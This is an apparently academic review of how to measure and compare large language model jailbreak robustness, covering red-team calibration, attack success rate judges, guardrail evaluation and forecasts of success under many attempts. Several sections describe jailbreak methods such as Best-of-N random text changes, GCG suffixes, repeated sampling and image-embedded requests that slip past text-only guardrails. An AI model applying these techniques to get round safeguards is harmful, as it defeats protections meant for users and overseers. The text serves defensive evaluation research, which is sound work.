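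The definition covers every attacker within the budget, including those who use methods nobody has thought of. Cryptographers can prove such claims only by assuming that some well-studied problem is hard, for instance that no method of solving it does much better than guessing. No comparable proof exists for a language model's refusals. The highest success probability that any attacker with budget t could reach is ε(t). A red team measures the success rate of one such attacker, so its result, sampling error aside, is a lower bound on ε(t). The test doesn't show how far below ε(t) that result lies.

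The budgets also differ enormously. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes more computation than anyone has, but they say that a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours is not secure in this sense.

Safe makers rely on tests instead of proofs. In the American standard UL 687, a safe rated TL-15 has resisted a skilled team for 15 minutes. The team may use common hand tools, portable electric tools, carbide drills and several other listed items. A safe rated TRTL-60 has resisted for an hour a team that may also use cutting torches. The clock stops while the team sets up or rests. The buyer learns from the rating which tools the attackers could use and how long they had, and can arrange for a guard or an alarm to bring help within that time.

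The comparison between safes and AI systems stops holding once an attack succeeds. A burglar who has opened one TL-15 safe still needs about as long to open the next, but anyone can copy a working jailbreak in seconds. The number of minutes a model resists attack is therefore a good guide only to how hard it is to break the first time.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, defines five classes of operation that might try to steal a model's weights, graded by the attacker's capability. The least capable is comparable to one competent person working for several days with up to $1,000. The third is comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. The most capable is a top-priority operation by a leading state, with about a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion.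 Each class has a matching security level, so a company at level three should probably be able to stop an operation of the third class.

These classes are easy to remember and cover very different threats, but people, time and money all rise together from one class to the next, so one person running hundreds of AI agents does not fit any of them well. The classes also describe theft from a company's computers, so a red team that uses them for jailbreaks has to add details such as the feedback the attacker gets from the model.

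### A points score for attacks

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Evaluators using its manual, Common Criteria (2022), score the "attack potential" an attacker would need for a particular attack by adding up points for five factors. Two examples from a guide for evaluators by IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, illustrate the scoring. In one, an expert spends up to two weeks modifying an attack tool found on the internet. In the other, a published tool already works on the product.

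| Factor | Possible points | Expert modifies a tool | Published tool works as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 to 19 | 2 (two weeks or less) | 0 (less than a day) |
| Expertise | 0 to 8 | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 to 11 | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 to 10 | 0 (unlimited access) | 0 (unlimited access) |
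| Equipment | 0 to 9 | 4 (specialised) | 0 (standard) |
| Total | | 12 | 3 |

A total of 0 to 9 is "Basic", 10 to 13 "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 "Moderate", 20 to 24 "High", and anything above that "Beyond High". The developer chooses the level of attacker that the product should resist, and the product fails if any attack at or below that level succeeds. A product with the 12-point weakness would pass at the Basic level and fail at the Enhanced-Basic level. A product can therefore pass even if the evaluators found weaknesses, as long as only a stronger attacker could use them. The evaluators list these as "residual vulnerabilities".

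The two totals also show why a score needs a date. IPA's examples differ only in whether someone has published a tool that works on the product, and a published tool lowers the score from 12 to 3. A score drops in the same way when an expert posts a jailbreak that took weeks to develop. IPA therefore tells evaluators to search for current tools every time instead of relying on an earlier evaluation.

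For AI systems, the list of factors is the most useful part of the method. The points are less reliable. Common Criteria acknowledges that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Adding them up can also give very different attackers the same score. A layman who works for three months scores 10, as does an expert who needs a day and specialised equipment. A developer worried about impatient criminals would want to know which of these attackers the score described.

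Evaluators can also disagree about the points. The manual works through an attack on a four-digit pass number that allows 5,026 possibilities. An attacker can try 60 an hour without locking the terminal, so the average attack takes about 42 hours. The manual gives this attack a total of 1. But it describes access to the terminal as "easy", which is worth one point, and an attack that takes more than a day earns another, so the total should be 2. The manual also defines "easy" access as lasting less than a day, so 42 hours would count as "moderate", which brings the total to 5. All three totals are far too low for the product to pass, but they differ by up to four points, the width of the whole Enhanced-Basic band.

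A bigger limitation is that evaluators can score only the attacks they have thought of. A product's resistance is the lowest score of any attack that works on it, so discovering more attacks can lower the measured resistance but never raise it. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from the Swedish defence agency that oversees such evaluations, says that evaluators will typically not recognise vulnerabilities that need a very high attack potential to exploit. Common Criteria adds that weaknesses that are hard to exploit individually may be easier to exploit in combination.

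### Effort as the security counterpart of time

Engineers describe a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked whether security could have a similar measure. They argued that time alone would not work, because a system can run indefinitely without a breach if nobody attacks it. Some attacks also take almost no time. A bribe may work at once, and its chance of success depends on its size.

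They proposed to replace time with the attacker's effort, a quantity that would combine money, hours, experience and ability. If E is the effort an attacker spends before the next breach, the security of a system is the function

S(e) = Pr(E > e),

the probability that it withstands an attack of effort e. From this an evaluator could calculate the average effort to a breach, as an engineer calculates the average time to a failure. How often the owner should expect a breach is a separate question, which also depends on how much effort attackers spend per month. Littlewood and colleagues preferred to keep the two apart, because S(e) describes the system whereas the amount of effort depends on who happens to want to attack it.

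The proposal needed a way to measure effort, and some of the same researchers joined a Swedish team to look for one. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues invited final-year computer engineering students at Chalmers University of Technology to attack a network of 22 workstations that other people were using for ordinary work (*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, 1993). The students had a particular interest in computers. They had normal user accounts and physical access to the workstations, but not to the central server. They had to work alone and report what they did, how long it took and what they thought they had gained.

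Thirteen students took part over seven weeks and sent in 37 reports of attacks and 25 of breaches, almost half of them in the first days. About two-thirds of their methods were standard ones they seemed to know already. Nine students tried the same well-known attack on a workstation. All nine succeeded, and seven went on to take control of the whole system. Some were disappointed that it had been so easy and stopped taking part.

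Olovsson and colleagues could not turn the results into a single measure of effort. Some students left out the time they had spent planning, and several worked on more than one attack at once. One student had heard of the standard attack but had to look up the details in manuals, so took much longer than most of the others, who simply tried it. The team had no way to put such differences in knowledge on the same scale as hours.

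Automation made effort even harder to measure. A student ran a password-guessing program for about 24 hours on 22 workstations and found seven passwords. The effort could be counted as one day, as 528 machine-hours, or as the time the student spent setting the program up. None of these includes the work of whoever wrote the program and gave it away. Anyone who records the effort of an AI red team has to make the same choice about what to count.

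A later paper, *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996), found more regularity when undergraduates again attacked a distributed computer system while researchers recorded their activity. It divides an attack into three phases. Attackers rarely succeed while they are learning, and mostly by luck when they do. They succeed much more often while they are trying standard methods. Once those run out, they have to invent new ones, and successes become rare again.

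During the standard phase, the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution. This means the chance of a breach in the next hour is the same however long ago the last one was. The chance of going t hours without a breach is e^(−λt), where λ is the average number of breaches per hour. If breaches come every four hours on average, an attacker has a 63% chance of achieving at least one in any given four hours. Engineers use the same formula for components that fail at random, so Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) concluded in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* that standard reliability methods might apply to security.

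The result covers only one phase, and the attackers were students working on systems that standard methods could break. It still affects how a report should count a red team's hours. If the rate of breaks is constant, ten people working for one hour should find about as many breaks as one person working for ten. But if testers spend their first hours learning, all ten may stop before they become effective. If a defence already blocks every standard method, its testers spend most of their time in the phase where breaks are rare and irregular, so the exponential formula is of little use. A report should therefore state how long each tester worked as well as the total.

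### Grading a team by what it finds

All these methods describe what an attacker has and assume that more of it means more breaks. A developer can instead measure a team's strength directly, by giving it systems with known weaknesses and counting how many of those weaknesses it finds. This extends the positive control from one breakable system to many. Statistical models can also estimate the strength of attackers and defences together from their results against each other, but with planted weaknesses the developer knows what there is to find.

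To do this, the developer prepares a set of systems and plants weaknesses in some of them. The team attacks them all without knowing which ones were altered, with the same access, feedback and budget as in the real test. The developer then records which weaknesses the team found and how long each took. Breaks in the unaltered systems also matter, because they mean that either the judge made a mistake or the developer had missed a real weakness.

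A team can break a larger share of systems than the share of weaknesses it finds, because one weakness is enough to break a system. A team that finds each weakness half of the time would break a system with three independent weaknesses 88% of the time. To work out how much evidence of robustness a failed attack provides, the evaluator needs the share of systems broken, which corresponds to q₁ in Kaur's formula.

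A small trial leaves q₁ very uncertain. If a team breaks nine out of ten prepared systems, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 55% to almost 100%. If a new system had an even chance of being fragile before the test and the team fails to break it, the chance that it is fragile is now between less than 1% and 31%. If the team had broken 90 out of 100 prepared systems, that chance would be between about 5% and 15%.

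Planted weaknesses can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Software engineers have used this method, called error seeding, since the 1970s. Suppose a developer plants 20 weaknesses and the team finds 15 of them, along with 6 that nobody planted. If the team finds real weaknesses as readily as planted ones, it has found three-quarters of the real ones, so there were 8 and 2 remain. But the team would get the same counts if real weaknesses were harder to find and it caught only 30% of them, in which case there were 20 and 14 remain.

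Planted weaknesses may well be easier to find than real ones, because the people who plant them draw on what they know, and the testers have often read the same papers. If a weakness comes from a published jailbreak, a red team that has read about it or an AI attacker that saw it in training may find it from memory. The trial then measures how well attackers remember known weaknesses, but the real test will require them to search for new ones. Olovsson and colleagues considered planting vulnerabilities so that their students would produce more data, but decided against it because the data might have been unrealistic.

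The measured rate is most misleading when the weaknesses that matter are of an unknown kind, because nobody can plant those. Suppose 60% of fragile systems have a familiar kind of weakness, which the team finds 90% of the time, and the other 40% have only an unfamiliar kind, which it finds 10% of the time. A trial with planted weaknesses would put the team's q₁ at 90%, but its true value is 58%. If a system had a 50% chance of being fragile before the attack, a failed attack would lower that chance to 30%, but using the trial's rate would give 9%.

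Planting more weaknesses of the familiar kind would make the 90% estimate more precise but no closer to 58%. A developer can get some idea of the gap by asking outsiders to plant kinds of weakness the team has not seen before, and by reporting the team's success rate for each kind separately. The developer can also wait until someone discovers a new kind of weakness, then check whether the team had found it in any system it had already tested.

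## When two attack success rates can be compared

If a trial with planted weaknesses shows that one red team is stronger than another, adjusting their ASRs for the difference makes sense only if both rates measure the same thing. Often they do not, because the people running a test make choices that change the ASR without changing the attacker or the defence.

### An attack success rate is an estimate

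Chouldechova and colleagues compare red teaming with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one, doctors use these percentages to estimate future patients' chances of survival. An ASR is likewise an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability is undefined until someone specifies what counts as success, which harmful requests attackers might make, what resources and information they have, and how to combine repeated attempts at one request.

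Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the two underlying probabilities would support the claim someone wants to make. A trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately estimates its underlying probability. A test fails this condition if its requests are not harmful or its judge makes too many mistakes.

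An invented example shows how much the attack success rate can change. An attacker makes ten attempts at each of ten requests. Two of the requests produce five harmful answers each, four produce one each, and four produce none. The evaluator then makes three cumulative changes.

| How the evaluator counts | Share of attempts that succeed | Share of requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
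| All ten requests, any harmful answer | 14% | 60% |
| Drops the two easiest requests, which turn out to be harmless | 5% | 50% |
| Counts only the one answer with the top harm score | 1% | 13% |
| Uses a judge that also flags 5% of failed attempts at random | 6% | 48% |

The attacker, the model and the answers are the same in every row.

### One attempt or any of many

The table's columns give the ASR per attempt and per goal. The per-goal rate, which *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) labels ASR@N, counts a goal as broken if any of N attempts succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues found a well-known paper that compared a per-attempt rate with a per-goal rate.

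In that paper, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested a method that varies the settings a model uses to generate text. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for GCG, a gradient attack that adds a string of characters to the request. But their method generated 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one answer per request. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each try, it has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 tries, so the comparison does not show which method is better. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries too, using the strings it generates before its final one.

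Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 answers per request under each setting. On the same model, the one-attempt ASR stayed near 20% under almost all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to many that had never succeeded before. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-attempt average, while the small chances, repeated over 49 tries, led more requests to succeed at least once.

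Repeating a plain request many times can work almost as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, each with about 50 attempts per request, against a baseline of one attempt with the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues tried each plain request 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat. In the earlier study, the best of the 17 methods scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a new jailbreak with an ASR@50 of 60% may be no better than repeating the plain request 50 times.

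### Requests that are not harmful

In Chu and colleagues' study, plain requests succeeded at the first attempt 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or the requests were not very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found many requests that were not very harmful, including one for tips on using adult dating apps.

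They also examined the ten requests in the political activities category, where Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one request, that it clearly would not for two, and that the other seven were borderline. Several requests asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, without giving it enough detail to do so. Answering yes to such a question is weak evidence that the model would do the task.

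The same problem affects claims that a model is more vulnerable in one area than another. If the requests about crime are harder to get answered than those about adult content, a difference in ASR may reflect only that difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues accept the comparison if both sets are samples of real user requests, because the rates then describe how often each kind of harm occurs in use.

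### Where the judge draws the line

Most researchers do not say exactly what they count as harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that only five developed their own definition of harmful, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to a judging program.

To see how much this matters, they ran eight judges from those papers on the same 1,040 answers, which GCG had drawn from two Llama models. A human annotator counted 48 successes. All eight judges rejected 918 of the answers and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes, so each judge's ASR depended on how it scored those 112.

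The cutoff alone changed the result. One judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and its ASR was 4.6% when the cutoff counted a score of 3 or higher as a success but 1.3% when only a 5 counted. Another judge scored from 0 to 10, and its ASR stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff tried because its scores clustered at the two ends of the scale.

The choice of judge also changed which model looked safer. By the human labels the two were about equal.

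| Judge | ASR on Llama-2 | ASR on Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 14 of Llama-3's answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 32 of Llama-3's refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the difference measured by OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and errors caused most of that difference. The human labels came from a single person, so they are only a reference point.

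Some judges also give different verdicts on the same answer from one run to the next. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted a success only if the judge called the answer harmful ten times in a row. ASRs fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, with one attack dropping from 96% to 80%, but the ranking of the attacks did not change. Turning off the judge's randomness eliminated the drop, though a judge without randomness can still make the same mistake every time.

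### Judge errors that favour the weaker attack

If α is the true probability of success, the judge's errors change the ASR it reports, on average, to

expected ASR = (share of real successes caught) × α + (share of failures flagged) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that attackers break equally often (α = 50%). The judge labels about 80% of the answers from each system correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge detects 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes. On the second system, those rates are 90% and 30%. Reporting only a judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference.

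Real judges have disagreed by more than this. In one paper that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put the ASR of a jailbreak at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, so Haiku went from looking safer than Sonnet to looking much less safe.

A judge has more chances to make a mistake when an attack makes more attempts. Suppose the judge catches every success but mistakes 1% of failures for successes. An attack that makes one attempt per request and succeeds on 40% of requests gets an ASR of about 41%. An attack that makes 100 attempts per request and never succeeds gets 63% if the judge's errors are independent. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that researchers check the apparent successes of many-attempt attacks by hand.

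*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a comparison in which Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, had the highest ASR of the attacks tested. It had the lowest once the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of judge-flagged answers that people agreed were harmful. This rough correction may understate Best-of-N's success, because when the judge flags several answers to one request, at least one of them is more likely to be harmful than a single flagged answer would be.

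The same researchers found that four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average. But they had people label only answers that another judge had already flagged, then balanced the sample between harmful and harmless ones. The sample therefore left out the plain refusals that make up most of a typical test and that judges usually get right.

Judges did much better on other samples. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers, one of 400 that included refusals and one of 330 that did not. JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, agreed on 89.5% and 93.0%. HarmBench's classifier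 came third on both sets. JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar, which use a single verdict from a language model, did noticeably worse. The sixth judge, JailMeter, also scored below JADES and StrongReject.

JADES's developers created the first set, which might have favoured JADES. But JADES also came first on the second set, which JailMeter's developers created. Mu ran five of the judges on the same underlying language model, so the results compare the judges' methods, not the versions of those judges that other researchers have used.

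A poor judge can still produce a roughly accurate ASR if its errors cancel out. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench counted 30 of the 257 failures in the second set as successes and missed 18 of the 73 real successes. These errors partly cancelled, so it would have reported an ASR of 26% when the human labels gave 22%. Against a strong defence, there are few successes to miss, so most errors are false positives. Even at JADES's false positive rate on the first set, which was the lowest of the six at 5.8%, a true ASR of 1% would appear as almost 7%.

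### Refusals that the guardrail did not make

An accurate ASR can still make a defence look more effective than it is. A filter in front of a model, often called a guardrail, may get credit for requests that the model itself refused. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds of refusal separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. This takes no extra work, because a guardrail that blocks a request returns a fixed message and the model never answers.

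WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, was tested in front of two open models that accept text and images. Each test used 100 harmful requests.

| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
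| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can bring about the first two situations. On one model, a pipeline with a text-only guardrail refused 91 of 100 requests in images, and one with a guardrail that also reads images refused all 100. The text-only guardrail made none of the 91 refusals, while the other guardrail made 99 of the 100. This difference matters when the model itself is less inclined to refuse. On such a model, image attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no guardrail, 59% and 61% with two text-only guardrails, and 2% with the one that reads images.

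The error in the last row of the table can occur only in a test. The attacks disguised each request, for example as a programming task, but the test software gave the guardrail the original wording. Attack success fell to 1%, compared with 25% to 48% when the guardrail received the disguised version. A stronger attacker would not expose this error, because the guardrail would still receive the original request and block it, however good the disguise.

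This correction concerns what the evaluator lets the defence see, whereas earlier ones by Athalye, Tramèr, Nasr and their colleagues all dealt with attacks that were too weak. Zhang and colleagues found that the mistake is easy to make, because some test programs and one popular benchmark do not clearly separate the original request from the disguised one. They did not find any published results inflated by this mistake. In their own tests of another defence, ECSO, the mistake made the reduction in attack success appear to be 63 percentage points, when it was actually 3 points and not significant.

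Measuring how much safer a guardrail makes a system requires testing the same model with and without it. The guardrail's share of refusals is not enough, because the guardrail may block requests that the model would have refused anyway. In this comparison, WildGuard cut attack success by 9 to 20 points when it read the disguised text and by 38 to 59 points when it read the original.

### What to hold fixed

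Before putting a difference between two ASRs down to the attacker or the defence, an evaluator needs to rule out the other causes. Most of them call for keeping something the same in both tests:

- The harmful requests, and the number of attempts at each.
- The written definition of success, the cutoff, and the judge's version and settings.
- The model's set-up. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one Llama model with several reasonable set-ups, and its ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Without the standing instructions that developers put before a conversation, it was 47%.
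- What each part of the defence reads, which should be what it would receive in real use.

Two attack success rates may not be comparable even if the same judge scored both, because the judge's error rates can differ between systems and between attacks. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. Some details of the two tests can differ. To compare a system's safety in English and French, for instance, an evaluator needs different requests and perhaps different judges, but the same definition of harm.

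Chance can also produce a difference. If attacks succeed on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 42% to 58%. Using the same requests in both tests makes it easier to rule out chance. Suppose one attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests and another on 60 of 150. If the two tests use different requests, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twelve. If they use the same requests, and the first attack succeeds on the same 60 as the second plus 15 more, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided less than once in 10,000 times.

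A large difference between two attack success rates can show up even with a poorly chosen judge. In the study by Wan and colleagues, an attack that suppresses refusals inside the model beat GCG by 58 to 91 points under all eight judges. If researchers publish the result of every attempt along with the model's answer, readers can check smaller differences by recounting the successes under another rule or with another judge.

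To compare two attackers, the evaluator keeps the defence the same and either gives both attackers the same budget or measures how much each needs to reach the same ASR. To compare two defences, the evaluator keeps the attacker's profile the same, but adaptive attackers can use different prompts against each defence. If a different team tested each defence, the evaluator cannot separate the teams' skill from the defences' strength, even with perfectly measured ASRs, unless other results connect the two tests, such as both teams' attacks on a third system.

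## How success grows with the number of attempts

Attackers with the same skill and access can still differ in how many attempts they make, and this is the easiest difference to correct for. ASR@N is the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds within N attempts. An evaluator who can make only 100 attempts at each request may want to predict ASR@N for the same attack at N = 10,000.

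### Why a single success probability fails

Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, so

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Measured success rates rise more slowly than this formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. From the one-attempt rate, the formula predicts 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. VentureBeat reports that when a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, where the formula predicts almost 100%.

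The formula overestimates the ASR because some requests are much harder to break than others. Suppose half the requests have a 9.9% chance of breaking at each attempt and the other half have a 0.1% chance. After 100 attempts, nearly all the easy requests have broken but only about 10% of the hard ones, so the ASR is 55%. The formula, applied to the average chance of 5%, gives 99%. For any N above 1, ASR@N is lower when requests differ in difficulty than when they all have the same average chance of breaking, because breaking a request a second time doesn't raise the ASR.

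Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, give limits on ASR that hold however difficulty varies across requests. If the ASR after n attempts is known, the ASR after a larger number N is at least ASR@n, the value if the remaining requests can't be broken. It is at most 1 − (1 − ASR@n)^(N/n), the value if all requests are equally hard. For a defence with an ASR of 30% after 100 attempts, these limits at 10,000 attempts are 30% and almost 100%. A useful forecast therefore needs an assumption about how difficulty varies.

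### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The main evidence about large numbers of attempts comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), in which Hughes, Price and colleagues tested a very simple attack. They made small random changes to the text of a request, such as altered capitalisation, and tried new versions until one drew a harmful answer. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and checked the apparent successes by hand. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single attempt with the unchanged request succeeded 0.6% of the time. The random versions drew harmful answers to 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

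For most models, the results roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR@N) ≈ aN^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. When the ASR is high, the left side is close to the share of requests still unbroken, so each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks that share by about the same factor. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with a high ASR.

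A power law is surprising here because the chance that any one request survives falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that both can be true because the easy requests break first, leaving harder ones that make the average chance of survival fall more slowly. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the number of requests with success probability near p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. Llama 3 8B's ASR rose faster than a power law. Every request had broken within the attempts allowed, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average down.

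### Forecasting from the spread of difficulty

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. The method assumes that success probabilities across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). When α is small, many requests have success probabilities close to zero, which makes them very hard to break.

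Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives the share of requests that survive N attempts:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) ≈ C × N^(−α).

B is the beta function, a standard integral, and C depends on α and β but not on N. Dividing this expression by the same one for n attempts removes C and leaves the "anchored" formula,

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α.

The evaluator measures ASR@n directly and has to estimate only α. To do so, the evaluator makes n attempts at each request and counts the successes. For any α and β, the model gives the probability of k successes in n attempts as

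(n choose k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β).

A program multiplies these probabilities over all the requests and searches for the α and β that make the product largest. If a request had no successes in 100 attempts, the fit still allows for a small chance of success per attempt, such as one in a thousand or one in a million.

Suppose two defences both have an ASR of 30% after 100 attempts, but α is 0.4 for defence A and 0.1 for defence B. After 10,000 attempts, the anchored formula predicts an ASR of 1 − 0.7 × (100/10,000)^0.4, or about 89%, for A and about 56% for B. The difference was already visible in the success counts at 100 attempts, when the requests that broke on A had done so about twice each on average and those that broke on B about ten times. Most of A's unbroken requests are therefore probably only a little harder than the broken ones, while most of B's are probably much harder.

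The next table gives the full Beta calculation for both defences.

| Attempts per request | ASR@N, defence A (α = 0.4) | ASR@N, defence B (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 13.8% |
| 100 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1,000 | 66.5% | 44.3% |
| 10,000 | 86.3% | 55.7% |

The anchored formula gives 89% for A at 10,000 attempts instead of 86% because it is an approximation that works best when n is much larger than β, and β is about 70 here. Feng and colleagues correct for this by replacing each number of attempts N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which gives 86%.

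B is the better defence against anyone who makes more than 100 attempts, although it looks five times as easy to break as A on a single attempt. Reaching an ASR of 90% would take about 22,000 attempts per request on A and 29 billion on B. Feng and colleagues remark in passing that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but their formula implies that it grows slowly.

### Tests of the forecasts

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 requests with three attacks: the random text changes from Best-of-N; ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that is added to a request; and Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model that rewrites the request. The targets were GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The three attacks, two targets and two judges made twelve combinations. For each combination, the team made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then forecast ASR@1000 from a random sample of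 100 attempts.

SABER was compared with a naive baseline that puts each request's observed success rate into the fixed-probability formula. The baseline predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, so its forecasts tend to be too low. These are the results on GPT-4.1-mini with HarmBench's own classifier as judge.

| Attack | Fitted α | True ASR@1000 | Naive forecast | SABER forecast |
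|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.16 | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random text changes | 0.37 | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.99 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

Over all twelve combinations, the average error was 1.66 percentage points for SABER and 12.04 for the baseline. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, but the individual results match the 1.66 given in the abstract.

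The average makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. In five combinations, the attack broke more than 98% of requests within 1,000 attempts, which made those results easy to forecast. In the other seven, SABER's average error was 2.3 points, and the largest was 6. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency, which matters to developers because a low forecast makes a defence look safer than it is. The test also covered only a tenfold increase in attempts, so it provides little evidence about forecasting from 100 attempts to 10,000.

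The ranking of the attacks also changed as the number of attempts grew. On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeded more often than the random text changes at the first attempt. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it, and at 1,000 they led by 17 points. ADV-LLM succeeded quickly on the easier requests but made slow progress on the rest, as its small α indicates. A red team that chose its attack after one attempt per request would have picked the weaker one for a long test. Comparisons of attacker strength therefore need to include the number of attempts.

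The value of α depends on the attack, target, judge and set of requests, so an evaluator cannot reuse a value from one test in another. For the random text changes, α was 0.37 on GPT-4.1-mini and 0.81 on Llama-3.1-8B with the same judge. Changing the judge lowered the Llama value to 0.54.

### Whether difficulty follows a Beta distribution

Feng and colleagues found that the observed success counts were consistent with a Beta distribution in nine of the twelve combinations. They attribute the other three to borderline results or to an excess of requests on which attacks almost always or almost never succeeded. One remedy is to combine several Beta distributions, as *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) does for evaluations with few attempts. Another is to assume that some share π of requests is unbreakable, in which case the ASR levels off at 1 − π, below 100%.

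Passing such a check does not show that the forecast is right. Singh and Singh proved that results from n attempts per request cannot in general determine the ASR beyond n attempts, even with an unlimited number of requests, because different spreads of difficulty can produce the same success counts up to n attempts and different counts after that. This complicates some advice from Feng and colleagues, who simulated a total budget of 10,000 attempts and estimated α most precisely by making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. This works well if the Beta assumption is true, but with so few attempts per request, it is hard to detect that the assumption is false.

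Singh and Singh measured the uncertainty on public data in which language models had tried maths and coding problems 10,000 times each. An unsolved problem corresponds to an unbroken request. On one set of maths problems, Llama-3-8B left 6.7% unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The success counts from 16 attempts per problem were compatible with an unsolved share anywhere from 0.1% to 17%. With 64 attempts, the range narrowed to between 6.6% and 6.8%. These ranges leave out the uncertainty from having a limited number of problems, but they show how much it can help to make more attempts per problem.

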